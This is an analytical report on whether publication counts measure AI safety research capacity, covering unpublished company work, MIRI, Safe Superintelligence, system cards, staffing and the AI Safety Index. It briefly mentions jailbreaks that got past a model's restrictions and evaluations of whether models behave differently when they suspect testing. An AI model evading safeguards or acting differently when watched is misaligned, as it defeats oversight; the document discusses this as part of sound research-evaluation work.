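Each of the three companies comes first in at least one row of the table and third in at least one other. Google DeepMind's lead in the number of papers is fairly secure. It has the longest list in Finke's data, even though its index starts only in 2023. The list is longest partly because Finke counted papers for DeepMind and blog posts for the other two companies. The size of DeepMind's lead is less certain, since the 969 papers include research from all of Google. OpenAI and Anthropic have no consistent order by number of publications. They are two papers apart in one study, and Anthropic is ahead in the other two.

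The contrast between companies and universities is more consistent. In Strauss and colleagues' data, all five companies have more citations per paper than any of the six universities, although Microsoft is only just ahead of the University of Washington. Adding OpenAI's missing citations would widen the gap. The companies' advantage remained after the researchers controlled for each paper's subject. Cottier and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that AI papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. Some of this advantage may be due to fame, because people who study or build on a popular product cite the papers behind it. Even so, the advantage suggests that a company's low paper count is poor evidence of weak research.

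Meta's position is the hardest to interpret. Epoch ranked it eighth of 23 companies by number of papers, well ahead of DeepMind and OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues counted 64 papers from Meta, the same as OpenAI and about a fifteenth of Google DeepMind's total. The two studies cover different years and subjects, but a fall that large is more likely due to incomplete records than to a collapse in Meta's research. Strauss and colleagues added papers from OpenAI's website but none from Meta's, so the tie probably results from where they looked.

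## Research that is never published

A more thorough search would fill some gaps in company records, but no search can find research that an institution keeps to itself. Outsiders learn about such research in several ways, some much more reliable than others. The institution may state its publication policy, or a former employee may describe it under their own name. Journalists may report what unnamed staff told them. Failing that, outsiders can only infer hidden research from the institution's staff, money or behaviour.

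### Reasons to withhold safety research

When IAPS counted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, it warned that leaving out unpublished work was potentially a significant limitation, and gave several reasons why companies might not publish. A paper can help adversaries. If a company explains how it detects requests for help with a biological weapon, an attacker learns what to avoid. Companies also compete with each other, and some methods make a model both safer and more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more useful. A company that finds the next such method may not want its rivals to have it. Foreign governments might benefit from the same results, so a company may also keep them secret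 for national security reasons. Finally, writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next project.

These reasons apply more to some subjects than to others. IAPS regards interpretability research as relatively unproblematic to publish, but considers some research on adversarial robustness safer to keep private. An attacker gains very little from a study of how a small model represents city names, but can immediately use a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. Even a paper about a defence can reveal what the defence fails to catch. Researchers still publish openly on robustness, and the three big conferences have accepted nearly 300 papers on it. The sensitive work is mostly companies' research on the products they are currently running.

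This makes it risky to compare subjects by the number of company papers. If the companies had published 80% of their interpretability studies but only 25% of their robustness studies, the 19 interpretability papers that IAPS counted would represent about 24 completed studies, and the 10 robustness papers would represent 40. A funder who wanted to support subjects that companies neglect might then pay a university to repeat robustness work that the companies had done but not published.

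IAPS tried to allow for this by asking how much research on each subject would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulations, or the usefulness of its products. It identified three subjects with few or no papers where it did not expect these incentives to grow much: model organisms, safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs), and risks from several AI systems interacting. A low count for these subjects is more likely to mean that little research is being done, because companies have less reason to work on them in secret. This is still an inference, and IAPS did not try to account for the values of a company's staff or leaders, who may care about a problem even if working on it doesn't benefit the company.

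### Publication review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A summary on Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* explains that the delays affected papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" or sensitive.

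DeepMind also blocked some papers entirely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and papers with comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind sometimes stopped researchers from publishing vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* lists OpenAI's models among those systems. Such findings are often safety research. If this reporting is right, DeepMind's public record omits some of the results a regulator would most want to read.

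DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with the academic world but acknowledged that its policy had changed, so there is little doubt that the review became stricter. The claims about particular blocked papers rest on anonymous sources. Many outlets repeated these claims, but they all relied on the same newspaper report, so they don't provide independent confirmation. The sources may also have had grievances. One told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and some researchers had left over the policy. Their accounts could still be true, but people who resented the review may have been more willing to talk about it than those who found it reasonable.

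An embargo lowers a paper count temporarily, while a ban on publishing a paper lowers it permanently. If a team finishes 20 papers a year at a steady rate, and the company starts holding each one for six months, only about 10 will appear in the first year, but 20 will appear in every later year. The annual totals would fall and then recover, although the team's output had not changed. Conference deadlines can lengthen the delay. A paper ready in April 2026 could have met that year's NeurIPS deadline, but after a six-month embargo it would have had to wait for another conference.

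Named witnesses could help establish how many papers DeepMind has blocked, but speaking out can carry legal risks. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that some DeepMind contracts in Britain forbid staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who resigned over Google's military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Google has since removed the restriction on former staff from its terms for new employees but not from existing contracts, though an executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. British law overrides such clauses when a worker discloses, in the public interest, certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but a complaint that the company delayed a paper would probably not qualify.

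### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Safety researchers also withhold work for reasons unrelated to profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, studied the theory of how to make advanced AI do what people intend. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Soares (2018), announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Because MIRI announced this policy, outsiders could know without leaks that it had unpublished work.

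Soares worried that a good theory of how to direct AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones. He compared it to probability theory, which can't classify pictures on its own but was central to the discovery of machine learning. He thought it very difficult to predict which insights would have such effects. He also expected MIRI to work faster in private, because its ideas were still too confused to be much use to outsiders and explaining them took time. Researchers had reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they did not have to consider whether an idea was dangerous before allowing themselves to have it.

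MIRI's papers were a poor guide to its work even before the new policy. Soares complained that no AI venue would take a paper whose main achievement was to make researchers less confused about a question. He apologised for writing academic papers that poorly explained what he had learned. He also said he had solved the original version of a problem on MIRI's research agenda and that the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Until then, a publication count would omit the result even though he had finished the research.

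He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and to judge the recruits, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with them. He also expected less feedback from outside scientists. Prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money, and anyone who tries to judge an institution from its papers has the same difficulty. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step useful if only because other researchers could learn from its consequences.

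MIRI kept growing at first. In *2018 in Review* (2019), it reported adding three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, and said it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. A lack of new papers at that time would not have meant that its capacity was shrinking.

By December 2019 MIRI saw steady progress in this research but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its senior staff had become more pessimistic. Soares wrote that the new research directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back. MIRI still published some research in 2020, and named two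 lines of theoretical work, Cartesian Frames and Infra-Bayesianism, as the most interesting.

Someone who assumed in 2019 that MIRI must be hiding important results, because it was secretive and had able researchers, would therefore have overestimated it. Able people often fail at hard problems, so the failure doesn't mean that MIRI lacked capacity. But the number of people on a hidden project is a poor guide to what they have found. MIRI's own verdict that the research failed is fairly credible, since institutions have little reason to exaggerate their failures. Without the technical details, outsiders can't judge whether the ideas were bad or MIRI was the wrong place to pursue them.

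MIRI did not run out of money, despite Soares's worry about donors. At the end of 2024 it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and partly because it had reduced its research ambitions. Its main supporters evidently did not need a steady flow of papers to be convinced. By then MIRI had moved mainly to communications and policy, and its technical governance team was preparing its new papers. A count of MIRI papers over the whole period would combine two very different programmes and leave out most of the work of a third, because that work was not published.

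### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 to build safe AI that is more capable than people. Two years later, the company had no public research results, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* ("Is Ilya's new model coming?", 2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. SSI's website had long contained little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. FutureSearch's forecast of the company's plans, *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, also found no model, product or paper. FutureSearch estimates that SSI has about 50 employees and has raised about $8 billion.

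In the earlier model, q is zero for SSI, so however many researchers it had, it would score zero in any publication count, the same as an organization with no researchers.

Some observers have tried to infer SSI's progress from its investors. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia would not have invested $5 billion unless it was reasonably certain that the research was making progress. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Nvidia agreed to the deal only after it obtained "rare access" to SSI's secret research.

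But Nvidia had other reasons to invest. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* says the money will probably return to Nvidia through purchases of its processors, in which case the deal could make sense even if the research had only modest prospects. Nvidia may also have been impressed by work that would make AI more powerful rather than safer. SSI pursues capabilities and safety as a single technical programme, so outsiders can't estimate how much of its effort goes to safety.

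Rumours about SSI have been even less reliable. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in the company, said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Other hints from people in the industry seemed consistent with his claim, and Globes described a supposed breakthrough that would let a model keep learning after its initial training. FutureSearch later noted that the rumoured release had not happened, and estimated an 8% chance that SSI would show anything in 2026.

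The most reliable information about SSI concerns its money, staff, and priority access to Nvidia's next generation of computing hardware. It is far ahead of most university groups in these resources. Its lack of publications is not further evidence about its capacity, because a company could publish nothing either to protect a breakthrough or because it has nothing to show. It would therefore be arbitrary to give SSI extra credit for secret research, or to conclude from its score of zero that it can't do any.

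### Safety work outside the usual venues

Some safety research is public but appears in forms that rankings ignore, notably system cards. Even one company can employ many people to test its models. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) ("Google moves its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a team of 90 specialists who assess Google's models. They study risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, how people use chatbots, and how chatbots affect them psychologically.

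A system card might report how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, whether it behaves differently when it identifies a situation as a possible test, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether long conversations make lonely people dependent on it. A university group could submit each of these studies to a conference separately and might end up with four papers. In a ranking based on conference papers, the company would get no credit, or credit for one paper if the compiler counted the system card.

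Counting each study in a system card would be fairer, but companies often run the same tests on each new model, so counting every repetition would mostly reward frequent releases. If three of a card's four studies used last year's methods and changed only the model, conference reviewers would probably not regard those three as new research. They would still be evidence of capacity, because repeating them takes skilled work.

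System cards can also appear long after the work they describe. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released its newest model without a model card, a document similar to a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no model card. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments with the Gemini release. If Google's statement was accurate, there were safety studies in early April that a count of papers or model cards would have missed, though the statement did not establish how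 many there were or whether they were any good.

The transfer of the 90 specialists may also cause an error in future counts. According to the iXBT article, Google was moving them from DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles government relations, lobbying and public policy. If they list the new department on their papers, DeepMind's total could fall even though nobody had left Google or changed research topic. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said it would keep its access to DeepMind and to computing power, and the company would continue to support outside publication. Some of her staff were less confident about their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers. If that access worsened, the team would have less capacity with the same number of people.

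Company blogs and incident reports raise similar problems. Finke's data largely missed one such blog, Anthropic's alignment blog. An incident report explains how an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and engineers may have to reconstruct thousands of the system's actions to write one. A good report is evidence that a company can investigate its own models. But a company with more accidents has more to report, so counting reports would reward it for failures.

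Government institutes may do safety work that they can't publish. The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models, and some of its findings may have to stay confidential. Officials will not want to publish a working method of misuse, and companies are more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the institute to keep their secrets. An institute might therefore increase its capacity partly by publishing less, because it would gain access to better models. Its paper count would then be a particularly bad way to compare it with a university.

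Unpublished findings can influence governments. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by turning them off for everyone. According to Sherwood News, Anthropic said officials had given it verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way for users to get round a model's restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the government acted after discussions with Amazon's chief executive, and that Amazon researchers had evaded some of Fable 5's restrictions with specific prompts. Anthropic played down the seriousness of the problem, but a robustness finding that reached officials in conversation seems to have contributed to a major government decision.

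### More safety work than the record contains, but a smaller share

Unpublished research makes the public record understate how much safety work companies do. It doesn't follow that companies devote more of their effort to safety than their papers suggest, because they also keep other research private. Let S be the number of safety studies that companies complete and K the number of their other studies, mostly on capabilities. If they publish a share a of the safety studies and a share b of the others, the ratio of safety papers to other papers is

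(S / K) × (a / b)

Whenever a is larger than b, safety looks like a larger part of the companies' research than it is. The table applies three pairs of invented publication rates to the companies' 255 safety papers and 1,272 others (16.7% on safety) in the data from Strauss and colleagues:

| Safety studies published (a) | Other studies published (b) | Safety studies completed | Other studies completed | True share of safety |
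|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 510 | 2,544 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 510 | 5,088 | 9.1% |
| 25% | 50% | 1,020 | 2,544 | 28.6% |

In the middle row, companies publish only half of their safety studies, but safety's share of their published research is almost twice its share of all their research. A critic could therefore be right that companies exaggerate their commitment to safety, and a company could also be right that it does more safety work than people realise.

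Most of the evidence suggests that a is larger than b for research on frontier models. Nanda's comments on Finke's study, which he made under his own name, suggest the same. The reported embargo at DeepMind applied to generative AI papers of strategic value. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes a wider trend of AI companies withholding research they might once have shared. Companies also have a reason to publish safety work, as IAPS expects a good reputation for safety to attract customers and talented staff. It cites surveys in which most people were concerned about the risks of AI.

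Concern about safety can be a reason to keep capability research secret. OpenAI predicted in its charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its traditional publishing. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises DeepMind for apparently avoiding publicity for its advances in general AI. The writer would rather nobody did such research, but argues that those who do should work somewhere that can keep it private, so that it doesn't feed an arms race. If a company followed this advice, safety papers would make up a larger share of its publications even if it did no more safety research.

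In some cases, though, a company may have good reason to publish a new method for training models more cheaply and to conceal a flaw in its own safeguards. The reports about DeepMind also suggest that a company may treat flattering safety results differently from unflattering ones. If it publishes studies in which its safeguards worked and holds back those in which they failed, readers will get too favourable an impression of its models as well as of its priorities.

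None of this evidence is precise enough to replace the invented rates in the table. To estimate a and b, someone would have to compare a company's internal list of completed studies with its publications and decide which studies counted as safety research. An independent auditor could do this confidentially and publish only the two percentages, which would reveal far less to attackers and competitors than the studies themselves.

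## Comparison with staff, money and expert ratings

If publication counts reflect capacity, they should roughly agree with other measures of an institution, such as its reputation among experts, staff numbers and spending. Researchers have made this comparison in detail for American computer science departments, but there is much less evidence on AI safety.

### Citations and reputation in computer science

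In the *US News* survey, heads of American computer science departments score each other's doctoral programmes from 1 (marginal) to 5 (outstanding). Vucetic, Chanda and colleagues (2018), in *Peer Assessment of CS Doctoral Programs Shows Strong Correlation with Faculty Citations*, tested how well citations predict these scores. They listed 4,728 tenure-track professors at 173 universities and looked up the number of citations to each professor's tenth most-cited paper, a measure they call t10. A professor with a t10 of 100 has ten papers with at least 100 citations each.

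They chose t10 because they could look it up by hand for professors without a Google Scholar profile. Among associate and full professors, the median t10 was 44 for those without a profile and 111 for those with one. Using only the profiles would have made many departments look stronger than they were.

Their best single formula predicts a programme's score s from two quantities:

s = 1 + 0.130√m + 0.218√c

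Here m is the median t10 of the senior professors, and c is the number of professors whose t10 is higher than that of 60% of all senior professors in the country. A programme with a median of 100 and nine such professors gets a predicted score of 2.95. Vucetic and colleagues averaged four formulas of this kind, and the resulting predictions correlated at 0.935 with the *US News* scores of the 119 programmes that had one.

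This is strong evidence that citations follow reputation in academic computer science, but it doesn't test paper counts. Someone with 200 uncited papers has a t10 of zero. The study also began with a list of every department's professors, and nobody has such a list for AI safety.

*Venue Analytics* (Keselman, 2019) came closer to testing counts. Keselman gave each conference and journal a value, higher for more selective venues, and added up the values of each university's papers. The resulting rankings correlated highly with established university rankings and with a ranking based on citations. He set the values by fitting statistical models that used researchers' papers to predict whether they were professors at a leading university, how much grant money they received from the US National Science Foundation, or their salaries. The three versions agreed well, with rank correlations between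 0.84 and 0.91. Computer science papers therefore carry some information about grants and salaries. Keselman notes that his method assumes good ideas lead to several papers in selective venues. This is often false of safety work that appears as software or company reports.

Citations matched reputation much less closely among less prominent departments. The correlation was 0.911 for the 62 programmes that scored 2.7 or more, but 0.360 for the other 57, which scored between 2.0 and 2.6. Vucetic and colleagues suggest that department heads don't know the lower-scoring programmes well enough to judge them.

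Part of the drop occurs simply because the lower group's departments are more alike, which makes the same errors larger compared with the differences between them. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the scores of all 119 programmes and about 0.2 for the lower group. If the errors were equally large throughout, this narrowing alone would reduce the correlation from 0.935 to roughly 0.55. The rest of the fall, from 0.55 to 0.36, may be due to the judges' ignorance. Either way, citations could not reliably rank the lower group's departments by reputation, and most safety groups are smaller and less well known than these departments.

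Reputation is also an imperfect standard. When the researchers added a score for the whole university to their formula, the fit improved slightly, to 0.942. Two departments with identical citations could then differ by up to 0.49 points because one belonged to a more famous university. The famous university may have a better department in ways that citations don't measure, but department heads may also be influenced by the university's name.

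The judges rated small and growing departments lower than their citations predicted. The University of California, Santa Cruz, which had fewer than 25 computer science faculty, would have scored 0.7 points higher on citations alone. New York University, which had grown quickly, would have scored 0.6 points higher. *US News* collected its ratings between 2009 and 2013, while the citations dated from autumn 2016, so some of the judges were probably describing departments as they had been years earlier. Expert ratings, like publication counts, take time to reflect a new safety group.

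### Totals and averages

In Britain's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, panels of academics read and grade papers from each university. This is a better test than a reputation survey because the judges have read the work. In *The Metric Tide*, Wilsdon and colleagues (2015) compared the grades of individual papers with citations and similar measures. They found low agreement and concluded that the measures could not replace the panels.

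Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, objected that the comparison should be between universities, because the assessment exists to judge universities and not single papers. Luck in citations and reviewers matters less over hundreds of papers. When they compared universities, they found fairly good agreement in some fields, particularly physics, clinical medicine and public health, but they did not single out computer science.

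They also separated totals from averages. A university's total is what matters for dividing up research money, while its average is closer to what people mean by quality. Totals agree more easily because large universities have more of everything. Suppose that x is a university's citations per researcher, y is the quality of its research per researcher, and n is its number of researchers. If n is independent of x and y, the correlation between the logarithms of the two totals, nx and ny, is

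(σn² + ρσxσy) / √((σn² + σx²)(σn² + σy²))

where each σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm and ρ is the correlation between log x and log y. If σx and σy are both half of σn, the totals correlate at 0.8 even when ρ is zero, meaning that citations per researcher reveal nothing about quality per researcher.

This agreement still helps in judging capacity, which depends partly on size, but a staff list would provide the same information more directly. In the American data, department size alone correlated at 0.676 with reputation.

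### Counting safety staff

The most direct way to find out how many safety researchers a company has is to ask it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, sent a questionnaire to the nine AI companies whose safety practices it grades in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute asked each company to name its technical safety teams and estimate the number of full-time staff. Five companies responded, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" technical staff in a centre that works on product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

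Z.ai has people with skills relevant to safety research, though it may not do much research on long-term risks. The index's own list of safety research includes no papers from Z.ai, so a reader of that list could easily conclude that nobody there works on safety.

Outsiders can also estimate staff numbers from public information. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, listed 70 organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimated the staff of each, for a total of about 600 full-time equivalents (two people who each work half time count as one). He estimated another 500 in non-technical work, such as policy.

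Such estimates are better for the whole field than for a single organisation. Readers corrected several entries in McAleese's earlier survey, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). The figure for Epoch fell from 10 to 4. One reader pointed out that a person listed at the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute, was already in the count for another Cambridge group. An error of six people hardly affects the survey's total of 300 technical researchers, but it would have made Epoch look two and a half times its actual size in a ranking.

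A list of known safety organisations also tends to miss professors in ordinary departments, as the list used for the conference count did. The three conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, more than one for each of McAleese's 600 researchers. A staff count that omits many of the authors will understate universities' capacity for safety research.

Gavin Leech (2020) made a broader argument of this kind in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He started from the number of academics in AI, rather than the number of papers at safety venues, and estimated how much of the academics' work was relevant to safety, whether or not they called it that. The result depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose 50,000 academics work on AI. If 1% of their effort is relevant, they contribute the equivalent of 500 full-time researchers, nearly as many as McAleese's organisations employ.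 At 0.2% the figure is 100, and at 5% it is 2,500.

Critics can object that work on image classifiers or fairness may help little with controlling very capable systems, and Leech's conclusion depends on at least some of that work helping. Another objection is that scattered effort can't simply be added up. A thousand academics who each spend 1% of their time on relevant questions could not do the work of a ten-person team that trains a deceptive model and studies it for a year.

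Both objections cast more doubt on academia's current contribution than on its capacity. The thousand academics have skills they could use on safety full time if someone paid them to, and neither a count of safety papers nor a list of safety organisations includes them. But Leech's method estimates the contribution of academia as a whole, so it can't show which universities have the most to offer.

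For companies, job advertisements are another clue. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found in March 2026 that research made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, around 50 of them in research. The study doesn't separate safety research from other research.

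Advertisements also describe the staff a company wants rather than those it has. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten appointments or none. A company that has just filled its safety team would appear to have lost interest in safety. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because research's share of openings falls when a company hires more salespeople, even if it hires as many researchers as before.

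### Budgets and computing power

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research, but their grants to outsiders are easier to find. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research, and Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic usually gives outside safety researchers $1,000 of free access to its models, and sometimes more. This support adds to the recipients' capacity, and any resulting papers will mostly count for the recipients' institutions.

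These sums are small compared with what the companies spend on themselves. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a dataset on staff, money and computing power, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year. A thousandth of that is about $40 million, more than twice the top of Google DeepMind's range. If Anthropic uses even a tiny part of its computing power for safety, it can run experiments that no university could pay for.

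Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power the leading developers own or rent, but these figures cover all uses. Nobody outside the companies knows how much goes to safety. Even with access to the accounts, the amount would be hard to calculate because some training makes a model both safer and more useful, and an accountant could count all, half or none of its cost as safety spending.

A promise of computing power is also weaker evidence than a record of its use. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much. A researcher who measured OpenAI's capacity by the promise would have overestimated it, although the team was publishing papers then.

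### The AI Safety Index

Expert ratings could in principle take all this into account, since a good judge knows about unpublished work, staff and equipment. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the companies. The experts included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert graded the domains closest to their expertise from A to F and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six results.

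Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI at 2.28, Google DeepMind at 2.01 and Meta at 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1. The report's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its tables give a C, which is consistent with the other companies' scores and grades.

Published research is itself one of the indicators. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had called IAPS's paper count crude, compiled most of the institute's list of research, and the institute's staff extended it to the end of May 2026. The list includes work since 2023 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, but excludes model cards. Anthropic has 46 items, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba four. The other four companies have none.

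This makes any agreement between papers and grades partly circular, to a degree that depends on which grade is compared. Research publications are one of four indicators for existential safety, which is one of six domains. With equal weights, they would determine about 4% of the overall grade. Without existential safety, the letter grades for the other five domains still put the top four companies in the same order.

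The circularity is much worse within existential safety. The three companies with at least 28 items received a D or D+, while the six with nine or fewer received an F. According to the report, the top three scored higher only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. The experts had the paper counts when they assigned these grades, so the grades can't confirm that the counts are a good measure.

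However, the experts gave OpenAI a higher grade than Google DeepMind in this domain, although OpenAI had 12 fewer items. Anthropic had 46 items but got only a D+, partly because some of the experts doubted that the research would solve the problem. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". A paper count cannot reflect such doubts, whether or not they are justified.

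The overall grade covers whistleblowing policies, military contracts and user privacy, and companies can also gain credit by answering the institute's questionnaire or endorsing a public statement against building superintelligence. The grade therefore does not measure research capacity, and a company with hundreds of excellent safety researchers could still get a poor grade for how it treats its users. The institute did not ask the experts which company could best carry out a difficult safety study.

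Grades can therefore change without any change in research. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI was fourth with 1.17 and Meta was sixth with 1.10. Seven months later, Meta had 1.32 and xAI had fallen to seventh with 0.65. xAI had no papers on the list in either year, but it had stopped answering the questionnaire, and the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

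Like publication counts, the index also depends on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the grades as based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private. A secretive company will tend to have few papers and low grades, so the two measures could agree because both reflect openness.

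### Six institutions compared

The table shows the measures for five companies and one university. The first column of papers comes from the index's list, and the second comes from the three-conference count, with credit for every affiliation. Strauss and colleagues collected the citation figures, which cover generative AI papers of all kinds. Empty cells mean none of these sources gives a usable figure.

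| Institution | Safety papers in the index's list (January 2023 to May 2026) | Safety papers at three conferences (2019 to 2026) | Citations of generative AI papers (January 2020 to March 2025) | Technical safety staff | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 51 | 8,127 | | 2.66 out of 4.3 (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 107 | 69,453 | | 2.01 out of 4.3 (2026) |
| OpenAI | 28 | 74 | 17,709 | | 2.28 out of 4.3 (2026) |
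| Meta | 9 | | 12,584 | | 1.32 out of 4.3 (2026) |
| Z.ai | 0 | | | 10+ (2026) | 0.88 out of 4.3 (2026) |
| Carnegie Mellon | | | 17,030 | | 5.0 out of 5 (2009 to 2013) |

Staff numbers are the closest of these measures to capacity, but the staff column is nearly empty. It omits Google's 90 risk specialists because they are only one team and the company's total is unknown. Carnegie Mellon's rating is the department heads' opinion of its whole computer science programme, so it can't be compared with the companies' grades.

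Anthropic is first in the index's list and in the expert ratings, but last of the three leading companies in conference papers and citations. Google DeepMind is first in conference papers and citations, and last of the three in the ratings. The index's list and its ratings are the two columns that agree best, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear in opposite order. Both columns come from the same publication, and the experts saw the list before they gave their grades.

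A correlation coefficient would add only false precision. Three companies can be ranked in just six ways, so two unrelated measures would rank them identically by chance one time in six.

The gap between the three leading companies and the other two is more consistent. Meta and Z.ai have far fewer papers in the index's list and much lower ratings, although Meta has more citations than Anthropic. The gap probably reflects a real difference in how much safety research the companies do and publish. It is weaker evidence about what they could do, especially for Meta, which has the money and computing power to build a large safety programme.

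## Changes over time in papers and in research capacity

Comparing institutions at a single moment can't show whether publication counts change when capacity does, but a rough comparison over time is possible for the field as a whole. In two surveys, McAleese estimated that AI safety organisations had about 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Between those years, safety papers at the three big conferences rose from 48 to 744, so papers per listed researcher rose from 0.16 to 1.24, nearly an eightfold increase.

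Much of the growth in papers came from people the surveys did not list. Safety researchers are very unlikely to have become eight times as productive in three years. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers available in full for 2026. Delay is one of several other things that can also make paper counts and staff numbers change at different rates.

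### The Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the Superalignment team four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which included OpenAI's existing alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company. Both leaders announced their resignations in mid-May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had lasted just over ten months, and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

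Three of the team's papers carry the name of one of its sub-teams. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to. GPT-4 trained on labels from a much weaker model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) broke down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million components, in the hope that people could interpret them. *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write easier-to-check solutions to school mathematics problems.

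| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the team |
| 14 December 2023 | Weak-to-strong preprint |
| Mid-May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resign, and OpenAI disbands the team |
| 6 June 2024 | Sparse autoencoder preprint |
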